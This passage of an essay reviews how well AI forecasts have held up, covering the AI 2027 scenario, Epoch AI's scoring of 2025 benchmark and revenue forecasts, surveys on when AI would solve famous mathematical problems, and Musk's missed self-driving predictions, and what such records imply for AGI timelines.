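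Kokotajlo's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, was more accurate than most forecasts. Todd reports an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event it places two years after publication would happen after 27 to 34 months, between mid-2027 and early 2028. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year. The scenario's accuracy so far is good evidence about the ordinary trends it extended, but its most dramatic events come later, once AI has taken over AI research, and its accuracy so far is weak evidence about that acceleration.

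Todd is not a neutral judge. He argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to review. But many of the numbers come from LEAP, which recorded them in advance.

People who followed AI closely and expected AGI soon predicted a single year of AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 such people, mostly early in their careers. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030.

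| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
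| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The test forecasts show no clear bias in either direction, but they were off by almost half on revenue and far too high on public concern.

### A thirty-year forecast that lasted two years

The forecasts were furthest off on famous mathematical problems. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem like those that carry a Millennium Prize. Todd gives their median as about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that, OpenAI released a solution to one such problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On 20 November, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, and Williams reports that on the same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result.

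Even a good forecaster will see some events happen before the median date. If the chance of success were the same every year, a median wait of thirty years would still leave a 4–5% chance of success within two. But many other tasks were also achieved earlier than the researchers predicted, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The 2023 survey had put the same achievement 27 years away, and after a year of rapid progress the researchers put it thirty years away. This fits Alexander's suspicion that forecasters give waits that merely sound right.

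Hardly anyone else expected it. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody can date, because it depends on insight rather than steady work. They rightly argued that such forecasts need much wider error bars, but also said the problem's age suggested a proof was probably not close.

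### Where progress came late

Forecasters have also expected advances far too soon, especially in machines that act in the physical world. In October 2016, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019, he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither prediction came true. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded it city by city.

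People expected driverless cars too soon because a good demonstration requires much less reliability than a good product. Imagine a car that makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles. It completes 98% of 20-mile demonstrations without one, so it looks almost finished. But if the product can make only one mistake per million miles, its makers still need ten years to get there, even if they halve the error rate every year.

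This is the best historical argument against using impressive results to predict when AGI will arrive. It applies most strongly where mistakes are dangerous and hard to undo. It applies much less to mathematics, where a model can fail a thousand times as long as one proof passes the checker. Office work falls somewhere in between.

Todd also finds that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters had expected. An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis of Metaculus forecasts found that users had underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and scientific publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, says that AI generally becomes more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but becomes more useful only at the slower rate predicted by people with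 long timelines.

Revenue is the main exception to that pattern. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. That is only about 0.3% of the US economy, so AI companies can beat revenue forecasts with little change in GDP.

### How much a good record says about AGI

Accuracy on short-range questions is little help in judging who is right about AGI. Among the 421 forecasters of 2025, those who expected HLMI later than 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference was too small to mean anything. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks. But the groups of participants differed so little in accuracy that a correlation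 would have been hard to detect.

Results can help distinguish between two views only where their predictions differ. In 2025, Erdil and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagreed by more than a decade about when AGI would arrive, largely because they disagreed about how much rising test scores matter. If one forecaster gives a test result a 50% chance and another gives it 45%, seeing that result shifts the odds toward the first forecaster's view by a factor of only about 1.1. Forecasts about the work AI will do unaided would distinguish the two views, but few people have recorded any.

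The record is more useful for judging forecasting methods than for judging individual forecasters. In most of these comparisons, extending a measured trend has done at least as well as expert intuition. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong describes how he and two colleagues studied five famous predictions and similarly concluded that models are better than expert judgement. A forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend, as LEAP's time-horizon forecasts show.

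The mathematics forecast was 28 years too late, but that error doesn't justify moving every survey date much earlier. AI mostly beat the forecasts on tasks that a computer can grade, while laundry and driving took longer than forecast. HLMI includes physical tasks like these, so successes in mathematics should hardly move its date. They should move the date for automated AI research much more, since much of that work consists of code and experiments with measurable results.

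Todd's rule for company leaders would turn Hassabis's October 2026 estimate of two to three years into a range from late 2028 to late 2035. But the rule is based on promises about the next six months, and it can fail badly over longer periods, as it did with Musk's robotaxis.
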